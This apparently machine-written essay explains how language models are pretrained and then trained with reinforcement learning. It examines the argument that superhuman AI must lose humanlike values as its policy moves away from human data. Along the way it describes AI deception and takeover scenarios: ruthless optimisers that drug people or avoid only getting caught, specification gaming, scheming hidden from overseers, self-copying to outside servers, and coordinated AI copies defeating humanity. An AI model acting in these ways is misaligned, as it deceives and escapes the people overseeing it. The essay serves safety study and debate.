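# Whether superhuman AI has to leave the human data distribution

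## How language models learn from people and then from results

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it in two broad phases. First they train it to predict text that people wrote. Then they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The chatbots and coding agents of 2026 are trained in both phases. Whether such a system can far exceed human ability and still behave in humanlike ways depends a good deal on how the second phase changes what the model learned in the first. A small arithmetic problem, finding the sum of all the prime numbers below 20, which is 77, can show how both phases work.

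### Predicting what people wrote

The first phase, pretraining, runs on a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum posts. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network receives the preceding tokens and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the training procedure compares that spread with the token the writer actually used. The error measure is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, averaged over all positions:

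$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. The loss at a position is 0.11 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, training adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) lists recent pretraining runs of 15.5 and 27 trillion tokens.

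A language model gets the lowest cross-entropy loss when it reproduces the proportions in which people actually answered, mistakes included. Suppose the question about primes appears many times in the training text, and a quarter of the writers answer 77 while the rest make a mistake. (The proportions are invented, and the calculations below treat every wrong answer as one outcome.) A model that gives 77 a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56 on the answer, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives it 0.9 would be right far more often, but its loss would be 1.75, about three times as high.

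The ideal product of pretraining is therefore a copy of the whole mixture of people who wrote the data, not of the average writer or the best one. The text so far narrows the mixture. The best probability to assign to 77 rises after a page from a number theory textbook, because most people who might plausibly be writing can add up primes, and it falls in a forum thread full of guesses. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as something like an author who has to model the characters in a story. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the algorithm for long multiplication. The model also needs some representation of what people believe and want if it is to continue a story in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job.

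A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it is awkward to use. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, which was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. This is quite a reasonable guess at what might follow those words on a web page.

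A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where outputs count as actions, but a base model has a policy too. The human prior is the part of that policy that the model takes from pretraining on human text and that later training starts from. It consists of tendencies of behaviour, thought and value, including grammar, arithmetic and the habit of apologising after a mistake.

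### Imitating demonstrations

Developers usually begin turning a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which is also called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good responses and continue training with the same next-token loss, typically computed only on the response. A fine-tuned model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", whereas a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as if the text were a quiz.

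The method is still imitation. If the demonstrations include a worked solution to the primes problem, the loss covers every token of it, including the list of primes, each running total, the phrasing, and the final 77. But the source of the demonstrations has changed. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Lambert contrasts this with Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe that he helped develop. It uses about a million examples, most of them from other language models such as GPT-4o. Those models had themselves learned from human text, so the demonstrations now often come from people only indirectly.

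### Learning from results

In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a problem, using a scoring method supplied by the developer. If the correct answer is a number, such as 77, the scorer can be a few lines of code that extract the model's final number and give a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the scorer can be a set of unit tests. Researchers call RL with checks like these reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

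In each round of a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model samples them from its probabilities. The scorer gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into "advantages" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

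| Final answer | What happened in the working | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 78 | Counted 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.58 |
| 75 | Left out 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 58 | Stopped at 17 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update then changes the weights to make every token in the first response more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely. Because one bad batch could otherwise wreck a good model, the algorithm stops rewarding an update for pushing a response's probability further in the same direction once it has moved by a set proportion, often around a fifth. Then the model samples again. Pretraining and fine-tuning pass over a given text once or a few times, but an RLVR run, according to Lambert, may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. After enough rounds, the model in this example might answer 77 in nine out of ten attempts.

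The scheme needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to each problem. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. This kind of training therefore has nothing to reinforce if the base model never finds a solution. A problem also contributes nothing when all four answers are right. For this reason, many developers select problems beforehand that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

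In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) express the quantity that RLVR maximises as the expected value of $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the correct answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, summed over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. The score does not depend on the reasoning text itself. A response that counted 1 as a prime and then misadded by one would still reach the correct answer, 77, and earn the same reward. Whereas fine-tuning on a demonstration penalises every departure from the demonstrated working, outcome-based training rewards any working that reaches the correct answer, whether or not a person would have written it.

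In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older form of RL used to train the first ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and the language model is trained using those predictions as scores. This suits requests with no checkable answer, such as a request to explain opportunity cost. RLHF samples, scores and reinforces responses as RLVR does, but its standard of success comes from human judgement, to the extent that the reward model has captured it.

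In practice, developers interleave all of these. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025 whose recipe many others copied, was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on filtered reasoning samples, a long RL run, fine-tuning on some 800,000 examples, and a final RL stage that mixed checkable problems with human preferences. Many of the examples in the third stage were the model's own outputs, which DeepSeek had sampled and filtered for quality. The model was trained to imitate these outputs, but they had been selected by results. For several 2026 models, developers go further by using RL to train separate specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then training one final model to match them all.

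### Measuring the distance from the starting point

All this training moves the policy, and researchers need a number for how far. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $P$ puts weight on outcomes that $Q$ makes unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take the primes problem with two outcomes, 77 and anything else. The base model $Q$ gives them 0.25 and 0.75, and the model after RL, $P$, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

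$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.25} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.75} \approx 1.15 - 0.20 = 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

Real responses run to thousands of tokens, so nobody can sum over all the possibilities. Trainers instead sample text from the trained model and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its value depends on which distribution comes first. With the base model first, the divergence between the same two distributions is 1.19 nats, which is the gap between the losses of 1.75 and 0.56 in the pretraining example. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, the unpredictability of the data itself, so a developer who lowers the pretraining loss is reducing the model's divergence from human text. The order matters most at the extremes. If a model always answered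 77, its divergence from the base model would be 1.39 nats with the trained model first, but infinite with the base model first, because it would give zero probability to answers that people do give. Sullivan and Koller put human language first when they define drift, while the penalty that developers use in RL puts the trained model first, so figures from the two conventions are not comparable. Under both conventions, a model moves away from human data even if it only stops making human mistakes.

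The KL penalty turns this measure into a leash. Instead of maximising reward $r$ alone, the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL and $\beta$ sets how much reward one nat of movement costs. Lambert derives the policy that does best under this objective:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

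The best permitted policy multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.25, it rises to only 0.48 with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, to 0.71 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$. But if the starting model produces the correct answer only once in a million attempts, $\beta = 0.1$ raises its probability to only about 2 per cent, so a penalty that hardly affects common solutions can severely limit rare ones.

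The formula also implies that two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had in the starting model. If clear working was fifty times as common in the starting model as garbled working that also reached 77, it remains fifty times as common at the optimum. Without the penalty, the objective does not distinguish between them. The model still starts from its human prior and learns only from text it generates itself, so the policy does not change at random, but the objective no longer explicitly keeps it close to that prior.

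Most RLHF systems still use the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect proxy, and optimising a language model hard against it exploits its flaws. Checkable rewards are harder to exploit, and as RL runs grew longer, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty to let the policy explore. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) omits it because it may restrict exploration, while the work on small search agents keeps it.

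### Why safety researchers follow this

Present models seem humanlike partly because they first learned from human text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many that pretraining taught the network to simulate. They note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and that Claude models express frustration over hard tasks although Anthropic did not explicitly train them to. If this account is right, people can predict a good deal about an AI system from what they know of people, and its failures should look like recognisable human vices. But RL takes a growing share of the computation used to train the most capable models, and Marks and colleagues expect that post-training on a much larger scale would make models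 less similar to their base models and leave more room for goals that belong to no humanlike character. Their impression from working with the models daily, which they have not tested by measurement, is that the account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it is plausible that the account will continue to hold, but also that it will become much less useful. A more pessimistic argument, in five premises, holds that the humanlike character must fade as capability rises.

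## The argument that superhuman capability erodes humanlike values

The argument starts from a limit on imitation and ends in a forecast about what developers will build.

1. A system that only imitates people cannot become far more capable than the people it imitates.
2. Any system far more capable than people must therefore get that capability from optimising for outcomes.
3. The more capability a model gains by optimising for outcomes, the further its policy moves from human data.
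4. A model keeps humanlike values only while its policy stays near human data.
5. Competition leads developers to take the extra capability whatever it does to the model's values.

The argument's conclusion is that developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and lack humanlike values, unless someone invents a way to prevent this.

Only part of this argument is deductive. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 if imitation and optimisation for outcomes are the only two ways to become highly capable, an assumption obscured by the word "therefore". Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that a far-superhuman system lacks humanlike values, but only if reaching that level of capability moves the policy far enough to lose them. Premise 3 does not guarantee this, because a policy could move a little with every gain in capability and never move that far. Premise 5 then adds the prediction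 that someone will build such a system, assuming that someone can.

The deduction is also invalid if "near human data" changes meaning between premises 3 and 4. Under one of the two KL conventions, a model that always answers 77 is infinitely far from its base model, but nobody would expect it to have lost its values by learning to add. Theory can help describe the limits of an ideal imitator, but the remaining questions are empirical, because premises 3 and 4 are about what happens inside trained networks and premise 5 is about companies and governments.

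### Imitation or consequentialism

The fullest recent statement of this argument is Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. Byrnes is a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how future AI might learn the way brains do. "Ruthless sociopath ASI" is his term for an artificial superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it and does not care whether anyone lives or dies.

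Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new scientific paradigm. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so there must be some explanation for how the AI finds actions that work. Byrnes claims that there are only two in practice.

Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean a way of choosing actions, not the family of ethical theories. A consequentialist system has what amount to desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, as reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms do by design. He calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because the search accepts any means that serves the objective. For example, it turns "It's good if the human is happy" into an instruction to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the person might do that. It likewise turns a rule against lying into a rule against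 getting caught. Byrnes is content to have ruthless systems play chess or design chips.

His evidence here is mostly the experience of people who built such agents before language models became dominant. It includes many cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers never intended. This is good evidence about search with a carelessly written objective, but much weaker evidence about a model with a human prior, because most of those agents had none.

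The other explanation is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes thinks language models owe their abilities almost entirely to pretraining, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* defends a similar view of pure imitators, on the grounds that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would therefore very likely not cause it either.

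From these two explanations, Byrnes concludes that AI can take one of two routes. In the first, language models keep getting their powers mainly from imitation and never reach superintelligence, but some other kind of AI eventually does. In the second, someone changes language models to draw on the full power of consequentialism, and they lose the protection that imitation gave them. He argues that both routes lead to ruthlessness by default, and that commercial pressure makes one of them likely because the market for AI that can invent sciences and industries is, by his estimate, worth a quadrillion dollars.

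Byrnes expects the new kind of AI, an agent that learns a model of the world, plans with it and trains on reward, much as he thinks the brain does. He has the same worry about David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. So he is not simply arguing that more RL will turn today's chatbots against people. If he is right about which route AI takes, premises 3 and 4 hardly matter, because the dangerous system would never have had a humanlike character to lose. Erosion is a risk in the case he considers less likely, where he thinks long learning from results would dilute what a model learned in pretraining.

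Byrnes uses history to defend the limit on imitation. People invented writing, science and industry with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa, and without training data on any of them. He doubts that language models sealed off for thousands of simulated years could do anything comparable. A model, he says, can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it cannot imitate how Joe changes well enough to invent a field of its own. In the comments on the essay, Victor Levoso objected that this describes a poor imitation of people, because people do invent things and a perfect imitator would therefore invent writing too.

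A later essay by Byrnes, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), shows how narrowly he understands imitation. If a programmer wrote a loop that collected new data and kept updating a model's weights, and the model kept learning, Byrnes would credit the loop rather than imitation. This makes premise 1 easier to defend but less informative about what developers can achieve with a larger system that includes an imitator.

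Other commenters asked why there should be only two explanations. One proposed letting a model reason at length and then training it on its best work, or embedding models in large conventional programs. Byrnes replied that the first approach would train the model on its own mistakes, which it would then build on. The second would have to supply whole new fields of knowledge through the models' input text, which models handle badly when their weights contain nothing similar. He added that he would expect to have heard of any other approach that could plausibly reach superintelligence. That is a fair reason for a researcher to bet that there are only two explanations, but it is weak support for an argument that depends on there being no others. Another suggestion was that people also learn from surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes replied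 that such learning improves beliefs, while his two explanations concern how a system chooses what to do.

He also described results that would confuse him. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a randomly initialised network using only RL with checkable rewards, and got a system that was not ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a model stayed decent after so much RL that its reasoning was unrecognisable in any language. He would "maybe" be confused if RL produced results that had a probability of around $10^{-100}$ under the base model, even with clever sampling. He notes that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. In all three cases, the human prior would no longer easily explain the model's abilities or good behaviour. A friendly coding agent that still reasons in English is therefore weak evidence against his view, even if its RL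 used more computation than its pretraining.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject premise 1 but reach an equally grim conclusion. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they ask *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* and answer that students can exceed their masters. An AI could learn general patterns of reasoning from people and apply them faster and with fewer errors.

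The main example is Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. If an AI were trained on texts written up to 1601 and had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal, it would lower its loss by working out how planets move, because the entries depend on where Mars was. Human text contains many such records of things the writers did not understand.

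The example shows that the training objective rewards insight beyond the writer's own. It doesn't show that training will find that insight, a distinction Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves. They mention studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and in early 2025 they judged that current models were "not quite there yet". They later added a note saying that AI systems have begun to do novel mathematics. Their other example, the Go program AlphaGo, is less helpful against premise 1 because it learned both from human games and by playing against itself, which is optimisation for outcomes.

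In place of the contrast between imitation and consequentialism, they divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome, so it is close to what Byrnes calls consequentialism. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to separate the two. Roughly, an agent that pursues its preferences without waste behaves as if it chose the action

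$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is the value it places on that outcome. Reality corrects the probabilities. Two good forecasters with the same information will come to agree about tomorrow's weather, but two good generals may want opposite outcomes to the war, because no observation corrects $u$. More computation and data should therefore make an AI's beliefs more accurate without making its goals any better.

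The theorem shows that a highly capable agent *can* have goals no human would share. It doesn't show which goals a network will acquire if it starts from human text, which is the question in dispute over premise 4.

Yudkowsky and Soares also do not think developers could avoid steering by training only for prediction. Superhuman predictions about the physical world may require new theories, and therefore experiments. Planning an experiment, and changing the plan when the magnets turn out to be too weak, requires steering. Modern training adds steering directly in any case. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of ChatGPT changing the punchline of a dirty joke because RL has taught it not to swear. Commercial pressure also favours steering. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they write that some simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure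 Alzheimer's disease, but that curing ageing seems to call for a persistent, strategic system. They do not expect the industry to stop voluntarily before it builds one.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* disagrees most sharply with the five premises about whether language models have humanlike values to erode. It compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, each as an individual. She does not get drunk in the process, and her predictions would suffer if she did. In the same way, it argues, a model that speaks kindly is performing, and whatever produces the performance is not very humanlike. On this view, moving away from human data could not destroy a model's humanlike values, because it never had them.

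The analogy works well for drunkenness, which would interfere with prediction, but kindness would not obviously do so. An actress also has wishes of her own before she takes the part, whereas a network starts from random weights and gets any wishes it has from training. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training gives it odd drives that have little in common with human motives, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, think the character a model plays explains much of its behavior. Proof that imitators can far surpass their teachers would weaken Byrnes's version of the argument but not Yudkowsky and Soares's.

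### Consequentialists with humanlike goals

A critic can grant premises 1 to 3 but reject premise 4, and with it the conclusion. Levoso suggested to Byrnes that language models trained with RL might become consequentialists with humanlike goals, because their training starts with imitating humans. Such a model would search for effective actions as hard as its task required, and its policy might not resemble any person's, but it would pursue aims it had learned from people. Humans are a precedent, since they make long plans and found companies, and most of them are not ruthless sociopaths.

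Byrnes accepts the precedent and thinks a workable method "probably exists". His research, described in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, uses people's innate social and moral drives as a starting point for giving AI good motives. This is why he says ruthlessness comes "by default". But evolution gave people those drives, and no one yet knows how to write an equivalent for an AI. A decent character may even require growing up in a human body among other humans. Levoso was arguing on the optimists' behalf but is gloomier himself. He thinks developers would probably make ruthless systems by accident unless they really knew what they were doing or were extremely lucky.

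Byrnes offers a "strategy-stealing" argument that training for results would not preserve a model's humanlike goals. Whatever a sincerely honest system does to earn reward, an equally clever ruthless system can copy, and it can also cheat when that earns more. Selection for results is therefore at best neutral between the two. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since people fall in love and care about their friends instead of maximising their number of grandchildren. Byrnes answers that evolution had no way to build a single drive to maximise grandchildren into a brain, and that people plan too poorly to have benefited from one.

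A commenter replied that the argument underrates how hard it is to keep up a pretence. People are good at spotting false friends, and the overseers of an AI could watch all its behaviour, run controlled experiments on it and examine its internal workings. Byrnes's argument assumes that they cannot read its thoughts. If they could, he expects that they would find scheming and that training the system against it would teach the system to hide it. Another commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep such a model decent by training its character throughout, partly because people tend to interpret new experience through the values they already hold, and a model might do the same. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, doubts that a humanlike character would develop well, since the training data contain no superintelligence to learn from. No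 experiment has settled the matter, because nobody has yet trained the kind of system in dispute.

Other objections leave this question aside and go after different parts of the argument.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| A model can outperform every person whose work it learned from | 1: imitation cannot go far beyond the people imitated |
| Joining skills that different people hold separately yields abilities no person has | 1, and with it the inference to 2 |
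| RL mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do | 2: optimising for outcomes supplies far-superhuman capability |
| Trained models remain measurably close to their base models | 3: capability gained this way moves the policy away from human data |
| Human knowledge has grown enormously without people ceasing to have human values | 4: humanlike values hold only near human data |
| Keeping a model close to human data costs little capability | 5: competition makes developers give those values up |

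One can also accept all five premises and deny that disaster follows, since they imply only that the systems will lack humanlike values. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that alien motives are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals and optimises for them extremely hard, but he denies that developers need to build such an AI. He thinks a system with quite inhuman motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He is most confident about systems of intermediate capability, which he hopes could help make their successors safe.

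## What "superhuman" and "leaving the human data distribution" can mean

The argument rests on comparing an AI system's abilities with people's and its behaviour with human data. Both comparisons can be understood in weak senses that shouldn't worry anyone, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication and a shopping list may contain a line nobody has written before. The five premises need stronger senses, though not all the same ones.

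### Ways of being superhuman

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints this among many rival definitions, including a scale on which "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" surpasses that human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The argument's conclusion concerns something close to AI++. Nobody has such a system to experiment on, so the evidence must come from systems that beat people at particular tasks or do ordinary work faster.

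Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his example of a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times the biological speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system, according to the definition the EA Forum takes from Bostrom's book. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot, though it need not be faster or better at anything people already do.

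*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares his three forms of superintelligence on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it ten times as fast, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. It is unclear what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. If so, a company that only ever trained imitators could still get a system of another kind through the imitators' research.

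Developers can run a model faster and in more copies by buying more computers, without improving the model. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, considers what the number of copies alone might make possible. He supposes that around 2036 an AI arrives that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky argues that they could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, even if no copy were cleverer than a skilled person. His figures come from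 one rough forecasting model, and he assumes the hostile coordination for the sake of argument, but even a tenth as many copies would be a very large workforce that never tires.

Whether such a workforce counts as superhuman depends on the comparison. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. They therefore require the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time. Those experts would put in hundreds of thousands of working years, and Karnofsky's copies would put in about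 a thousand times as many. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence.

Discoveries may not increase in proportion to the years researchers work. A commenter on the reading-group guide claimed, from his own unpublished count of major advances, that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a thousand times as many researchers would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

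Byrnes gives a different reason in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He imagines a procession of competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for one hour and leaves notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would never invent it, however many there were, because it takes longer than an hour to absorb what the others have built. When his imaginary optimist says that even leading experts go only a small step beyond what they were taught, Byrnes replies that people "collectively and over time" go much further. His version of premise 1 therefore compares an AI system with what civilisation does over centuries, a standard that an AI could fail to meet while still being better than every living mathematician.

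An AI can also fall outside the human range through breadth, without beating the best person in any domain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, gives each person a score in every domain and draws the convex hull around these profiles. The hull contains every profile one can get by averaging people. An AI inside it is "minimal AGI", and an AI that beats every person in every productive domain is "supercompetent". Suppose a chemist scores 10 in chemistry and 2 in law, and a lawyer scores the reverse. Every average of the pair totals 12. An AI that scores 9 in both totals 18, which puts it well outside the hull, but it isn't supercompetent because the chemist is still better at chemistry and the lawyer at law.

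Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one slip ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task 37 per cent of the time. A worker who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete it 90 per cent of the time. A system that reliable could complete work that almost nobody completes, even if an ordinary professional could do every individual step.

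At the other extreme, a system can beat the best expert at one task and do nothing else, as AlphaGo does at Go and AlphaFold does at predicting the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues don't count either as superintelligence because both are narrow. They measure systems against people using 2010 technology because better tools let people do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. With no limit on tools, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task.

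### Ways of leaving human data

"Leaving the human data distribution" is at least as ambiguous. Levoso complained that Byrnes's phrase about going "arbitrarily far past human training data" mixes two things, thinking in ways very unlike people and inventing things instead of reusing old reasoning. Byrnes answered that he had invention in mind. But a system might be said to leave human data in any of these ways:

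- It produces an output that nobody has produced before.
- Its policy lies at a large statistical distance from its base model's.
- It finds solutions that its base model would practically never sample.
- It faces situations that no person has faced.
- It uses concepts or reasoning that people cannot follow.
- It learns from a training signal other than imitation.
- It has motives that no person has.

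Statistical distance is the easiest of these to measure and perhaps the easiest to misread. KL divergence weights each change by how often it occurs, so frequent small changes count for much more than rare large ones. The model that learned to answer 77 nine times in ten moved 0.95 nats from its base model. If training made another model go from copying itself to a stranger's server once in a trillion responses to once in a thousand, and nothing else changed, its divergence would be about 0.02 nats with the trained model as the first argument, and smaller still with the order reversed. A developer who looked only at KL divergence would conclude that the arithmetic training caused the bigger change.

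A model can also face unfamiliar situations without changing at all, because deployment can present it with situations that no training text describes from experience. Genewein and colleagues list the ability to copy an AI together with its memories, then pause or restart the copies as needed. No person has had to decide whether to shut down a duplicate who shares her memories, though novelists have imagined it, which may give a model some guidance. A base model facing this choice would have no human precedent to follow, even though its distance from the base model would be zero.

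The training signal, by contrast, describes how a model was trained, which is a poor guide to whether its behaviour is human. RL that makes the answer 77 more common uses a signal other than imitation, but it only reinforces responses the base model already gave. Fine-tuning on another model's outputs is imitation, but of a model rather than a person.

An output that humans would rarely produce doesn't have to come from a mind unlike ours. *Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026) describes human intelligence as a point, or at most a small region, in a space of possible capabilities, and argues that far better systems might need representations quite unlike ours. Its main example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which a person would have played with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A good imitator of human players that sampled 10,000 moves in the same position would play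 it about once, so the move's rarity doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was beyond human understanding.

Motives are even harder to infer from outputs. An accountant who plans to empty the firm's account next month can write the same emails this month as an honest colleague. A model can also do something no person could, like recite a million digits of pi without a mistake, from a motive common among people, such as helpfulness.

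### Why everything has some probability

Researchers often describe a solution as "outside the support" of the base model. In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. The last step of a language model makes this set very large. The network gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

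$$\pi(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so the model gives every token a positive probability at every position. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. Strictly speaking, the base model's support therefore contains every text of finite length, including proofs of theorems nobody has thought of and instructions for curing diseases that are now incurable. RL cannot take a model outside that support. Generation software can set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but users can turn this off.

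A very low probability for one particular text doesn't show much either. If each token in a plain 20-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 20, the whole sentence has a probability of about $10^{-26}$. At the same rate, an unremarkable 77-token passage has a probability of about $10^{-100}$, the figure Byrnes gave for results that might confuse him. He presumably meant something stricter, since he allowed for clever sampling. The useful quantity is the chance that the model produces *any* text that does the job.

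Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, define it this way. For each question $x$, they take $s(x)$, the total probability of all responses that pass the check, and call the question accessible if $s(x)$ is above a chosen threshold $\epsilon$. In an experiment with $n$ independent samples, the chance of seeing at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - s(x))^n$$

If $s(x)$ equals $1/n$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is about 63 per cent. If $s(x)$ is a hundred times smaller, the chance is about 1 per cent, and the researchers will probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. A model that fails 8,192 times in a row, one of the sampling budgets in their study, might still have a success rate as high as 1 in 2,700. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an RL-trained model solved 96 per cent at the first attempt and its base model solved 12 per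 cent, but with 2,048 attempts at each puzzle both solved all of them. The number of attempts allowed therefore determines whether training seems to have brought most of these puzzles within reach or none of them.

Other researchers set the threshold on single tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), for instance, counts how often RL favours a token that the base model gave a probability below 0.01. The right threshold depends on what is at stake. A developer who wants correct proofs cares about how many attempts they can generate and check. For a developer worried about sabotage, a rate of one in a million is high if the model answers a billion requests a day.

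### Which human data

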